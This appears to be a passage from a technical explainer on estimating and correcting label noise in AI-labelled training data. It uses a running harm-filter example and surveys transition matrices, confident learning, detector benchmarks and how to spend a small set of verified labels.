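*Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (Kye, Choi and colleagues, 2021) combines the same estimator with relabelling. During training, the model replaces labels that it confidently predicts are wrong, which changes the corpus's error matrix. The method therefore re-estimates the matrix at every training step, using a small batch with equal numbers of trusted items from each class. If the model replaces a correct label with a wrong one, the updated matrix makes later training rely less on the replacements. The theoretical bound on the estimated matrix's error depends on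 the number of trusted items per class, although small batches did little harm in practice.

### Finding the matrix without verified labels

Some methods estimate the matrix from the noisy labels alone. The classic approach uses *anchor points*, items that certainly belong to one class. Suppose a message is unmistakably a threat. If the AI labels messages like it harmful 79% of the time, 79% belongs in the top left cell of the matrix. Patrini and colleagues trained a network on the noisy labels. For each label, they found the item with the highest predicted probability of that label and copied the network's probabilities for that item into the matrix.

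This makes a whole row depend on the network's output for one item, and neural networks often give unreliable probabilities. de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, use a group of items instead. In the running example, their method would work like this:

1. Split the corpus in half, and train a model on the first half to rank messages by how likely they are to carry the label "harmful".
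2. Rank the second half, and accept the top of the list. Place the cut-off where the share labelled harmful is highest, but accept at least a minimum number of messages.
3. Count the labels of the accepted messages. These shares form the row for harmful messages.

The procedure then repeats for the harmless class. The procedure needs a good ranking but not accurate probabilities, which are harder to learn. In experiments on images of letters and digits, its error kept falling as the data grew, while the error of the anchor-point method levelled off.

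De Juan and colleagues also prove a limit on the error for a finite dataset, which they believe is the first for this problem. One part of the limit shrinks as more items are accepted, and the other is a bias from accepted items that belong to the wrong class. At the rates of the running example, if 2% of the messages in even the purest possible selection were actually harmless, the bias could reach 5.5 points. They warn that the method may work poorly for rare classes, where a pure selection is hard to find.

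A more basic weakness of anchor points for AI labels is that the clearest items are also the easiest to label. Suppose 70% of harmful messages are plain and the AI catches 95% of them, while the other 30% are disguised and it catches 41% of those. Overall, it catches 79%. But the messages at the top of the ranking would all be plain, so the method would estimate that the AI catches 95% or more. The 76 harmful messages in a random verified sample include both kinds, so they give the right average.

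In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) select "likely clean" items by checking whether models' predictions match the labels. A model trained on these items then estimates the matrix for the whole corpus. They train a model with the matrix, blend its predictions into the labels, and repeat. Unlike most such studies, theirs used labels from automatic annotation tools. The method reduced the error rate by about a quarter on average, but it has the same weakness as anchor points when errors are systematic. If the AI always labels a certain disguise harmless, the models will learn to do the same, and the mislabeled items will count as clean because the predictions match their labels.

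The matrix of label confusions can also be estimated from several labels per item. The minimum is three, as with the Dawid–Skene method, and the labels must be independent given the true class and right more often than not. Three AI labellers that tend to make mistakes on the same items would fail the independence condition. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that the three-label minimum holds even if the matrix differs from item to item. The three labels can also describe different properties of an item. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that when items have several tags each, two other tags can serve as the second and third labels if they meet the independence condition. For a message, these could be tags for insults and for mentions of weapons.

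### Preference pairs

The same algebra applies when each item is a pair of answers with one marked as better. If a share ε of the marks is reversed at random, ε is the only unknown in the matrix. An auditor can estimate it by asking experts to judge a random sample of pairs without seeing the marks. If the experts disagree with 40 of 400 marks, the estimated ε is 10%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

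Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a common way of training language models on such pairs. It makes the model more likely to produce the answer marked better and less likely to produce the other. Backward correction replaces the DPO loss for each pair with

[(1 − ε) × (loss as marked) − ε × (loss if reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

When ε is 10%, the two weights are 1.125 and −0.125.

Corrections that assume one error rate for all pairs did poorly in a recent comparison. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained three small language models on a public preference dataset and compared their answers with those of the same models trained by plain DPO, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. Averaged across seven test sets per model, cDPO, which treats every label as somewhat uncertain, won 46.1% of comparisons, and rDPO won 48.7%. rDPO is probably the corrected loss described above, though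 the paper's citation for it leaves some doubt.

The algebra requires every pair to have the same chance of a reversed mark, so these results don't refute it. Mistakes are surely more common when the two answers are close in quality, and in some pairs neither answer is better. Cho and colleagues propose a method that treats pairs individually. It keeps a mark if the model in training strongly prefers the same answer, and reverses the mark if the model strongly prefers the other one. In between, it discourages a strong preference either way. The method won 59.0% of comparisons on average. However, it relies on the model's own preferences to decide which marks are wrong. If the labeller and the model both favour long answers, the method will treat that bias as correct. Experts could test this by checking a random sample of the pairs it reverses.

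### Noisy rewards

In reinforcement learning on maths problems, a model writes answers and an automatic checker, called a verifier, gives each a reward of 1 if it seems correct and 0 if not. Verifiers can be quite unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based verifier rejected were correct, and had often been rejected because of their format. Some AI judges made the opposite mistake, accepting 35% to 67% of wrong answers that began by announcing a step-by-step solution.

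If the checker accepts a share ρ₀ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ₁ of correct ones, backward correction replaces the reward R with

(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to a single answer. With ρ₀ = 10% and ρ₁ = 20%, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The average is then exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

Cai and colleagues also derive a forward correction that needs only ρ₁. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ₁ and rejected ones a weight of ρ₁ − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in this example. The weights average zero for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training pushes the model away from wrong answers. To estimate ρ₁ during training, they send a random share of the rejected answers to a small AI and count how many it accepts. Any mistakes this second checker shares with the first go unnoticed.

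With real checkers, the forward correction produced small gains. A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 41.1% accuracy on six maths tests after training with the rule-based checker, and 43.1% with the correction added. It averaged 29.6% when an AI judge was the only source of rewards. In a harsher artificial test, the checker wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. Training on these rewards lowered a smaller model's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, but adding the forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

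It isn't clear that these gains come from correcting the checker's errors. The forward weights are the checker's reward minus a constant, 0.8 in the example. In this kind of training, subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the average direction of the updates, because rewarding all answers equally favours none of them. With constant error rates, uncorrected training therefore moves in the right direction on average, only more slowly. The standard training procedure also rescales the rewards within each group of answers to the same problem, and the corrected weights skip this step. When the checker rejects a whole group, for example, the usual rescaling gives no training signal, while the forward weights make every answer less likely. This difference may explain much of the improvement, and it would also explain why a wrong value of ρ₁ hardly affected the results. Comparing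 the forward weights with uncorrected rewards minus various constants would help settle the question.

### When errors depend on the item

A single matrix can improve the average while making some groups of messages worse. Consider the disguised requests again, of which the AI labels 41% harmful. A model trained on the raw labels learns to give them a 41% chance of being harmful. Forward correction raises this to

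(41% − 6.2%) / 0.727 = 48%

which is still too low for a filter that blocks at 50%. The correction is too weak because the matrix says that the AI catches 79% of harmful messages, which is far too high for this group.

Suppose the AI also confuses news reports about violence with threats, and labels 45% of them harmful. If these reports make up a tenth of harmless messages, and the AI wrongly flags 1.9% of the rest, it still flags 6.2% of harmless messages overall. An uncorrected filter would score the news reports at 45% and let them through. Forward correction raises their score to 53%, so the filter blocks them all. Because the AI rarely flags harmless messages overall, the correction treats most of the "harmful" labels on news reports as real harm. Correcting for overall error rates exaggerated the false trend in toxic news comments in the same way.

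*Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) calls matrix methods inherently limited, because the matrix is hard to estimate accurately and may not apply to real data. A verified sample largely solves the estimation problem, but the matrix may still not apply. Matrix methods can be useful even when errors depend on the picture, which violates their assumption. Kye and colleagues reported the best results of their time on Clothing1M, which has such errors. Overall accuracy can improve even if a small group gets worse, so engineers should also test the corrected filter on the groups they worry about.

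The natural remedy is a separate matrix for each item, but *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022) notes that noisy labels cannot determine such matrices without further assumptions. For example, if the AI labels 41% of some kind of message harmful, such as the disguised requests, the labels look the same whether these are all harmful messages that it usually misses or all harmless ones that it often flags.

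*Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists several assumptions that researchers have proposed to break the tie, including a maximum error rate. Another is that an item's matrix depends on its parts, so each item's matrix mixes the same few basic matrices in different proportions. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) assumes that each item has one component that determines its true class and another that contributes to the labelling mistakes. In a disguised request, these might be the request itself and the cover story. Separating them is difficult without already knowing which labels are wrong.

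*A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents Relabeler, a system that finds and repairs wrong labels. One of its networks outputs a matrix for every item. The system first divides the corpus into items whose labels fit those of similar items and items whose labels don't. From the second group it learns what mistakes look like, and it adds imitation mistakes to the first group to create training examples for the matrices. To repair a suspicious label, it multiplies the probability of each class, judged from the item, by the probability that an item like this one from that class would get the label it has. It then picks the class with the highest product. The researchers planted item-dependent errors in five datasets and counted the wrong labels that remained after the repair:

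| Dataset | Left from 20% wrong | Left from 40% wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clickbait headlines, 2 classes | 1.7% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 10 classes | 4.0% | 7.5% |
| News articles, 4 classes | 6.8% | 14.0% |
| Computer code, 2 classes | 19.9% | 36.4% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 100 classes | 20.3% | 34.5% |

Relabeler removed over 90% of the errors on headlines when 20% of the labels were wrong. It removed almost none on code, and it slightly increased the number of errors on CIFAR-100 because only 38% of its changes were right. Relabeler uses no verified items, so its users can't tell from its output which case applies. A random verified sample would show whether the error rate had fallen.

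An auditor who suspects that disguised requests are the problem can also estimate a separate matrix for them. The verified sample would contain only about 23 harmful disguised requests, so the AI's 41% rate on them would have a standard error of 10 points. Reducing that error to 2 points would take about 600 such requests. Engineers would also need to know which of the 100,000 messages are disguised, and the AI failed at recognising them.

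## Finding and down-weighting individual bad items

The verified sample in the running example shows that about 9,000 of the 100,000 labels are wrong, but it identifies only 36 of them. To repair or remove the others, engineers need a *detector*, a program that scores every item by how suspicious its label looks.

Suppose a detector flags 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. In the running example, it would flag 7,200 wrong labels and 9,100 correct ones. Deleting every flagged message would cut the error rate from 9% to 2.2%, but more than half of the deleted messages would be correctly labeled. In a corpus of the same size with 1% wrong labels, the detector would flag 800 wrong labels and 9,900 correct ones, so 93% of the deletions would be mistakes. Experts could review the flagged messages instead of deleting them, but reviewing all 16,300 in the running example would take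 one person over six weeks.

### Weighting items by their effect on the verified sample

Engineers don't have to choose between keeping an item and deleting it. They can give it a weight, which sets how strongly it influences training. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, use verified items to set the weights. Their method repeats these steps throughout training:

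1. Draw a small batch of corpus items and calculate each one's *gradient*, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would increase the loss on that item fastest. Training moves the parameters the opposite way.
2. Take a trial training step in which every item has an adjustable weight, starting at zero.
3. Measure the loss on the verified items after the trial step, and work out how it would change if each weight rose slightly.
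4. Give a weight of zero to every item that would raise the verified loss or leave it unchanged. Weight the others in proportion to how much they would lower it, and scale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Undo the trial step and take a real one with these weights.

The calculation in steps 3 and 4 comes down to a dot product. If g_i is the gradient of item i and g_v is the average gradient of the verified items, then before scaling

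weight of item i = max(0, g_i · g_v)

Take a model with only two parameters and a verified gradient of (2, 1). Item A is a threat that the AI labelled harmful, with gradient (1, 1). Item B is a similar threat that the AI labelled harmless, with gradient (−2, 1). The dot products are

A: 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3

B: −2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −3

A trial step of size 0.1 on A alone would lower the verified loss by about 0.3, and the same step on B would raise it by about 0.3. A therefore gets a weight of 1 and B gets 0. If B's gradient were (0, 1) instead, its dot product would be 1, and the weights would be 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B.

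Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels changed at random. With 1,000 clean images it reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for ordinary training. But random weights, which contain no information about which labels are wrong, reached 86.1%, so most of the gain in this test probably didn't come from identifying bad items. The researchers suggest that random weights make it harder for a network to fit the noise.

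A harder test changed 40% of the labels to one particular class and supplied ten clean images per class. The method reached 86.7%, compared with 69.5% for random weights. A simpler approach did almost as well, reaching 85.2% by stopping ordinary training early and finishing with a round on the same 100 clean images. Plain training on verified data does even better in the comparisons in the next section.

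The method needs few verified items. In a similar test, cutting the clean set to 15 images lowered accuracy by about two points, and using more than 100 didn't improve it further. Training takes about three times as long as usual. The method recalculates the weights for every batch, so it doesn't produce a fixed list of bad items to inspect.

### Changing labels instead of weights

Item B is a good example of a threat with the wrong label, so giving it a weight of zero wastes it. If the model assigns equal probability to both labels for B, swapping the label reverses B's gradient to (2, −1). Its dot product with the verified gradient is then 3, so B becomes as useful as A.

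*Meta label correction* uses the verified sample to learn how to correct noisy labels. In *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais, 2021), a second network trains alongside the main model. It takes an item and its noisy label and outputs a new label, which can be a probability such as "70% harmful". The main model takes a training step towards the new labels. The procedure then measures the main model's loss on the verified items and adjusts the second network so that its labels would have reduced that loss further.

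Relabelling can recover more information than weighting, but its mistakes do more harm. Wrongly down-weighting a correct item loses one example, while wrongly relabelling it adds a new error to the corpus. The second network also has to learn how to change labels from a few hundred verified items. In the running example, only about 23 of those are disguised requests, so the network could easily learn to correct the labels of plain threats but not those of disguised requests.

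### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method for finding wrong labels without any verified items, using only the noisy labels and a model's predicted probabilities. The model must not have trained on the items it is predicting, because it might have memorised their labels. Engineers can ensure this by splitting the corpus into four parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the other three.

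To see how it works, take 100,000 messages in the same proportions as the experts' sample. The harmful ones divide into plain threats and disguised requests as in the previous section. Suppose the model has learned perfectly how often the AI labels each type harmful:

| Type of message | AI label: harmful | AI label: harmless | Model's probability of "harmful" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain threats | 12,650 | 650 | 95% |
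| Disguised requests | 2,350 | 3,350 | 41% |
| Harmless messages | 5,000 | 76,000 | 6% |

The method sets a confidence threshold for each class, equal to the average probability the model gives that class across items with that label. Here the threshold is about two-thirds for "harmful" and 92% for "harmless". Separate thresholds matter because models are often less confident about some classes, especially rare ones.

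The method then counts each message in a table by its label and the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If a message reaches several thresholds, the method uses the class with the highest probability. If it reaches none, the method leaves it out.

| | Confidently harmful | Confidently harmless | Left out |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **AI label: harmful** | 12,650 | 5,000 | 2,350 |
| **AI label: harmless** | 650 | 76,000 | 3,350 |

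The suspected errors are the 5,000 messages labelled harmful that look harmless and the 650 labelled harmless that look harmful. The method scales each row up to the full number of messages with that label and estimates about 6,300 wrong labels in total. It can also rank the suspected errors by the model's probability for the given label minus its highest probability for any other class, with the lowest scores first. If the model gives a plain threat labelled harmless a 5% probability of being harmless and 95% of being harmful, the message scores −90 points and goes near the top of the list.

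All 5,650 suspects are mislabelled, but the corpus contains 9,000 wrong labels. The other 3,350 are the disguised requests that the AI labelled harmless. The model gives them a 59% chance of being harmless, which reaches neither threshold. They make up most of the harmful messages the AI missed, and a filter trained on the cleaned corpus would still learn to let them through.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label under certain conditions, even if the model's probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. One condition is that errors depend only on the true class. If the AI had missed disguised requests and plain threats at the same rate, the method would have found all 9,000 errors.

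### Why suspects need checking

Some items flagged as suspect in real datasets aren't errors. ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, has separate classes for missiles and projectiles, and Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 images of missiles were labelled "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so these labels are imprecise rather than false. Their method, confident learning, helps find such overlaps, but somebody has to decide which flagged items to count as errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the items confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match the errors that people recognised.

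Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined 11 datasets for training harmless language models in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*. The datasets were built from collections such as Anthropic's red-teaming conversations and BeaverTails. Their tool, Docta, represents each text as a list of numbers so that similar texts lie close together. The method relies on close neighbours usually having the same true class. Docta estimates the error matrix from how often neighbours' labels agree, and flags items whose labels conflict with those around them. Zhu and colleagues reported finding and fixing label errors in an average of 6.16% of the items.

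The 6.16% figure depends on the assumption about neighbours, so the true error rate could be higher or lower. Like the methods in the previous section that use no verified labels, Docta would probably miss a mistake that the labeller made on every similar message. It could also flag a correct label on an unusual message whose neighbours belong to the other class.

An auditor can measure both kinds of mistake by having experts check a random sample of flagged items and another of unflagged ones, then weighting the results as described earlier for non-random samples. The auditor can also use the flagged sample to decide what to do with the remaining flagged items. If 95 of 100 flagged labels are wrong, automatic relabelling may be reasonable in a two-class corpus. If only 40 are wrong, deleting or relabelling all the flagged items would do more harm than good for most purposes, and experts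 should review them individually.

### How well detectors find real errors

Many tests of detectors use planted errors, which are often easier to find than real ones. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared both kinds. Each detector flagged a share of the items equal to the corpus's error rate, so a perfect detector would have flagged every error and nothing else.

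One test used the majority-vote crowd labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, about 9% of which are wrong, as in the running example. Applied to 100,000 items with 9,000 errors, the results would be:

| Detector | Errors missed | Wrong labels flagged | Correct labels flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average over training | 23% | 6,900 | 2,100 |
| Any disagreement with the model | 30% | 6,300 | 2,700 |
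| Final training loss | 34% | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| Confident learning, default version | 52% | 4,300 | 4,700 |
| Random choice | 91% | 800 | 8,200 |

The best detector averages the network's class probabilities for each item over every pass through the training data, then compares the average for the labelled class with that of the strongest alternative. Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels, so the average still reflects early predictions that differed from the label. This detector needs only one ordinary training run, and it was at or near the top in most of the tests.

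The comparison is slightly unfair to confident learning, because its own rule flagged fewer than 9% of the items and the benchmark filled the remaining places at random. But when both methods flagged only as many items as that rule did, confident learning still missed more of the errors (55%) than the best detector (45%).

Real errors were harder to find than random errors planted in the same photographs. When the corpus used individual workers' worst labels, 40% of which were wrong, the best detector missed 12.6% of the errors. With planted errors, it missed 7.2% when 20% of the labels were wrong and 5.7% when 50% were wrong. On Clothing1M, a collection of shop pictures with web labels, it missed 28% of the errors.

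Pickler and colleagues used verified items to choose which part of training the best detector should average over, but verifying 10% of the crowd-labelled images reduced the share of errors it missed only from 23.3% to 22.3%. A random verified sample is more useful for estimating how many items to flag. The benchmark took that number from the known error rate.

CleanPatrick, the collection of skin photographs described earlier, is a much harder test. Its 933 crowd workers gave 496,377 answers and judged 32% of the diagnoses clearly wrong. Gröger and colleagues measured how often a detector scores a random wrong diagnosis as more suspicious than a random correct one. Confident learning did so 48% of the time, about the same as chance. BHN, which uses a small clean set, reached about 55%. The best method, SelfClean, compares pictures with others of the same and different classes, and reached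 58%. Of the 100 diagnoses each method ranked most suspicious, at most 35 were wrong, compared with about 32 in a random 100.

The crowd's verdicts, which served as the answer key, may be part of the problem. Three dermatologists checked 400 pictures covering the full range of those verdicts, from surely correct to surely wrong. The verdicts implied that at least 80 of the diagnoses were wrong, but a majority of the dermatologists called only 33 clearly wrong. The dermatologists also agreed poorly with one another. SelfClean and confident learning still scored only 56% and 55% when judged by the dermatologists' answers, though 33 errors are too few for a precise comparison.

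Gröger and colleagues also tested SelfClean on CIFAR-10 with the crowd labels, and it scored only 61%. Pickler and colleagues got good results from the same labels, but the two tests probably measured different things. Gröger and colleagues describe the original CIFAR-10 labels as the noisy set. If they counted an original label as wrong whenever the crowd disagreed with it, most of the "errors" were the crowd's mistakes, and no detector could find them by looking at the original labels.

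Automatic tools did much better at finding duplicates than at finding wrong diagnoses. On CleanPatrick, the 1,000 pairs of pictures that SelfClean ranked as most similar were all near-duplicates. A tool can find duplicates by comparing the pictures, but spotting a wrong diagnosis requires medical knowledge that a model trained on the wrong diagnoses may not have.

None of these benchmarks covers text. The averaging method is probably the best starting point for a corpus of messages, but an auditor would need to check how well it works there.

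### Rare items with correct labels

Critics of automatic cleaning object that it discards rare but correct items. A detector measures how unlikely a label is according to a model, and the correct label on an unusual item can be rated very unlikely.

This can be a serious problem for the disguised requests. Suppose engineers delete every message whose label differs from the model's most likely answer. The model gives disguised requests a 59% chance of being harmless, so this rule deletes the 2,350 that the AI correctly labelled harmful and keeps the 3,350 that it labelled harmless. The corpus's overall error rate falls from 9% to 3.6%, but every disguised request left in it has the wrong label. Training a filter on the cleaned corpus instead of the original would reduce the chance it gives these requests of being harmful from 41% to almost zero.

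By default, confident learning deletes none of the disguised requests, because it keeps uncertain messages. Another version uses the scaled table to estimate how many items in each class are mislabelled, then deletes that many, starting with those whose labels have the lowest predicted probability. It would delete the 5,000 harmless messages labelled harmful, then about 670 correctly labelled disguised requests to reach the estimated number.

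Because the default rule is cautious, it missed 52% of the errors in the test on real crowd errors, while flagging any disagreement with the model missed only 30%. A benchmark that counts errors without separating them by kind of item will favour flagging any disagreement, even though that rule does more damage to the disguised requests.

The same weakness appears in real data. Pickler and colleagues observed that most detectors did no better than random choice in one of Clothing1M's 14 classes, where the subset with checked labels contains 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones. When wrong labels are this common, a model trained on them has little basis for distinguishing the correct ones.

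Ren and colleagues explain why training loss alone cannot distinguish a rare item from a wrong one. Methods for noisy labels favour items with a low loss because those are more likely to be correct, while methods for rare classes favour items with a high loss because those are more likely to be rare. A corpus with both problems needs outside information, which a verified sample can supply.

They tested this on images of handwritten fours and nines, with 200 times as many nines as fours. With ten verified images, five of each digit, their method kept the error rate within about two percentage points of its level on balanced data, while the standard remedies for class imbalance did much worse. All the labels were correct, so the test shows only that a few verified items can protect a rare class. The verified set was also balanced on purpose, and a random sample of ten would most likely have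 contained no fours.

Deleting suspect items is easier to defend when a corpus has good items to spare, as it usually does. Pickler and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing suspects improved models despite imperfect detection, because keeping the wrong labels would have hurt the models more than keeping the lost good items would have helped. This argument is persuasive for common kinds of message, since a filter learns about as much from 12,000 plain threats as from 13,000. It is much weaker for disguised requests, which are scarce and mostly mislabelled already.

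Engineers can test for the problem before they delete anything by running the detector on the verified sample. The 400 messages in the running example should include about nine disguised requests that the AI correctly labelled harmful. If the detector flags seven of the nine but only 5% of the other correct labels, the engineers should have experts review the flagged messages instead of deleting them.

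## Whether to spend verified labels on auditing or on training

So far, engineers have used the 400 verified messages to measure the corpus, build the error matrix and test detectors. A simpler option is to fine-tune the filter on the messages' correct labels. *Fine-tuning* means further training a model that has already learned from a large amount of text. In some experiments, a few dozen correct labels used this way were more useful than thousands of noisy ones.

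### Which uses conflict

Training the filter on the 400 messages doesn't invalidate the estimate that 9% of the AI's labels are wrong. The AI wrote those labels before the experts checked any of them, and training the filter afterwards doesn't change them.

The two uses conflict when someone wants to know how good the new filter is, or how good the corpus is after the filter has relabelled it. A neural network trained on the 400 messages can memorise them, so it could get all of them right and still miss a third of the harmful messages in use. Even if it doesn't memorise them, it adapts to their peculiarities, so its error rate on them is, on average, lower than its error rate on new messages.

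Choosing between models has a similar effect. Suppose engineers train 20 versions of the filter, each wrong on 9% of all messages, and keep the one that does best on the verified sample. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the one they keep will typically have an error rate of about 6.3% on that sample.

The simplest remedy is to train on 200 of the messages and test on the other 200. But the test half contains only about 38 harmful messages. If the filter catches 34 of them, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from 76% to 96%.

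*Cross-fitting* uses every label for both training and testing. The engineers divide the 400 messages into five groups of 80 and train five filters, each on four of the groups. They then test each filter on the group left out of its training. The test now includes all 76 harmful messages, and if the filters catch 68 of them, the interval narrows to roughly 81% to 95%. Each filter is trained on only 320 messages, so the result probably slightly understates how well a filter trained on all 400 would perform.

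Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, worked out the best split when the aim is to estimate an average over a whole corpus. They estimated the mean score that critics had given in 80,610 wine reviews, using the text of the reviews and a limited number of known scores. The typical errors, in points on a scale from 80 to 100, were:

| Use of the known scores | 1,000 scores | 10,000 scores |
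|---|---:|---:|
| Average them | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Train a model on all of them and average its predictions | 0.325 | 0.076 |
| Train on some and measure the model's bias on the rest | 0.072 | 0.022 |
| Measure the bias of an AI that had no extra training | 0.071 | 0.025 |

Training on all the scores gave the worst estimates. The model's predictions were too low on average, and no scores were left to check for this bias. A better training procedure might have reduced it, but confirming that would have required held-back scores.

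With 10,000 scores, the best split used only about 10% for training. If s of the n labels go to training, the variance of the final estimate is roughly

V(s) / (n − s)

where V(s) is the variance of the trained model's errors. More training lowers V(s), but with diminishing returns. On the wine data, raising s from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers V(s) by 7% and leaves 11% fewer scores for measuring the bias, so the estimate gets worse.

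In the running example, the AI has already labelled every message, so a checker exists. Using 100 of the 400 messages to improve it is worthwhile only if the variance of its errors falls by more than a quarter. Its squared correlation with the experts' labels would have to rise from 0.51 to over 0.63, which is a lot to expect from 100 messages when only about 19 are harmful. When Ye and colleagues started from AI models that could already predict the scores, they followed a rule that led them to use just 30 to 250 labels to adjust the predictions and the rest to measure bias.

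### Fine-tuning on the verified items directly

*Weak labels* are cheap, noisy labels from sources such as keyword rules or crowd workers. By 2023, researchers had published many methods for learning from them, and on certain datasets the results matched those of models trained on correct labels. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) pointed out that these methods also relied on verified examples, often thousands, to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. They asked what would happen if the verified examples were simply used for training.

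The experiments used eight English datasets. Four were for classifying texts (news topics, two kinds of review, and types of question), two for recognising relations in sentences, and two for finding names. The weak labels came mostly from simple rules. All five methods trained the same language model, RoBERTa, which is very small by today's standards. The methods were ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels, the reweighting method of Ren and colleagues, meta label correction, and two forms of self-training (BOND and COSINE), in which a model learns partly from its own predictions.

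Without verified examples, the methods barely beat the weak labels they learned from, and some did worse. Choosing the settings on weakly labelled examples worked no better than choosing them at random. Reweighting and meta label correction couldn't run, since both need verified examples at every step. A handful of verified examples was usually enough to make the methods useful, and the benefit levelled off at around 30 per class.

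But fine-tuning directly on the same examples soon did better. With ten per class, it beat COSINE, one of the strongest methods, on three of the four text classification datasets. The relation datasets often needed 10 to 20 per class. There were exceptions:

- With fewer than five verified examples per class, COSINE did better.
- On news topics, COSINE was still about one point ahead of one common form of fine-tuning at 20 examples per class, though another form beat it.
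- For finding names, 50 verified sentences were enough on CoNLL 2003, but OntoNotes, which has 18 classes, needed 400.

Even those 400 sentences were only 0.3% of the number COSINE had trained on.

Engineers can train on both weak and verified labels. Zhu and colleagues trained first on the weak labels and then on the verified ones, which matched or beat more elaborate methods that were also followed by training on verified labels. With 50 verified examples per class, adding the weak stage improved on training with the verified examples alone by less than one point on six of the eight datasets.

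The second stage helps mainly through verified labels that contradict the weak labels used in the first. Results dropped substantially when more than 70% of the verified labels agreed with the weak ones, and they were best at around 50%. In the running example, 91% of the experts' labels agree with the AI's, so only 36 of the 400 messages would teach the filter something the AI got wrong. For training, the experts should look for disputed messages, such as those where a second AI disagrees with the first, but auditing requires a random sample. This conflict is probably more serious than the reuse of labels, because cross-fitting can't make a selection of disputed messages random.

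### A reply from harder tasks

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reproduced these results and argued that the datasets were too easy. On four of six older datasets, a model trained only on verified labels needed fewer than 200 of them to match one also trained on weak labels. It needed more than 1,000 on two harder datasets, one of questions to a bank, labeled by 77 types, and one of product reviews, labeled by 31 categories. On a third harder dataset, about unfair contract terms, it still hadn't caught up after using all 200 verified labels.

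The disagreement is smaller when labels are counted per class. A thousand labels spread over 77 types is about 13 per type, close to the ten per class that Zhu and colleagues found. In the contracts dataset, over 90% of the sentences belong to one class, so 200 of them contain at most about 20 examples of the other eight classes combined.

The quality of the weak labels also matters. For a dataset on how chemicals affect proteins, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the labelling rules with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience. The rules' precision rose from 55% to 63%, and the number of verified labels needed to match the results from weak labels doubled from about 800 to 1,600. Weak labels gave a large advantage only when there were few verified labels. Training on the weak labels first raised accuracy from 50% to 63% with 100 verified labels, but only from 77.3% to 77.8% with 803.

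A harm filter may need more than a few dozen verified messages even though it has only two classes, because "harmful" covers many kinds of message and the rare kinds behave like rare classes. The 400 messages include about 23 disguised requests, perhaps with 15 different cover stories. The AI's labels are 91% correct, far better than those rules, so discarding them would be a mistake.

### Good and weak labels on one budget

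*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) compares different ways of dividing each budget between good labels, which cost $1 in an imaginary currency, and weak labels, which cost $0.10. A language model with half a billion parameters produced the weak labels. Mallen and Belrose trained a larger model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, first on weak labels and then on good ones. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of common-sense and science questions, so guessing would score 50%.

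Averaged over five tasks, the best policy depended on the budget. Up to $64, it was to buy only weak labels. At $256 and $512 a mixture was best, and from $1,024 only good labels were worth buying. They reported accuracies for three of the tasks:

| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels bought |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
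| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

The mixture at $1,025 barely conflicts with the policy for the five tasks, because weak labels at that ratio take only about 4% of the budget.

The first few hundred weak labels are useful because the model learns what the task is from them. After that, it has learned most of what it can from weak labels, including their mistakes, and money is better spent on correct labels. With a $257 labeling budget, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% when the correct labels went to the questions the model was least sure about.

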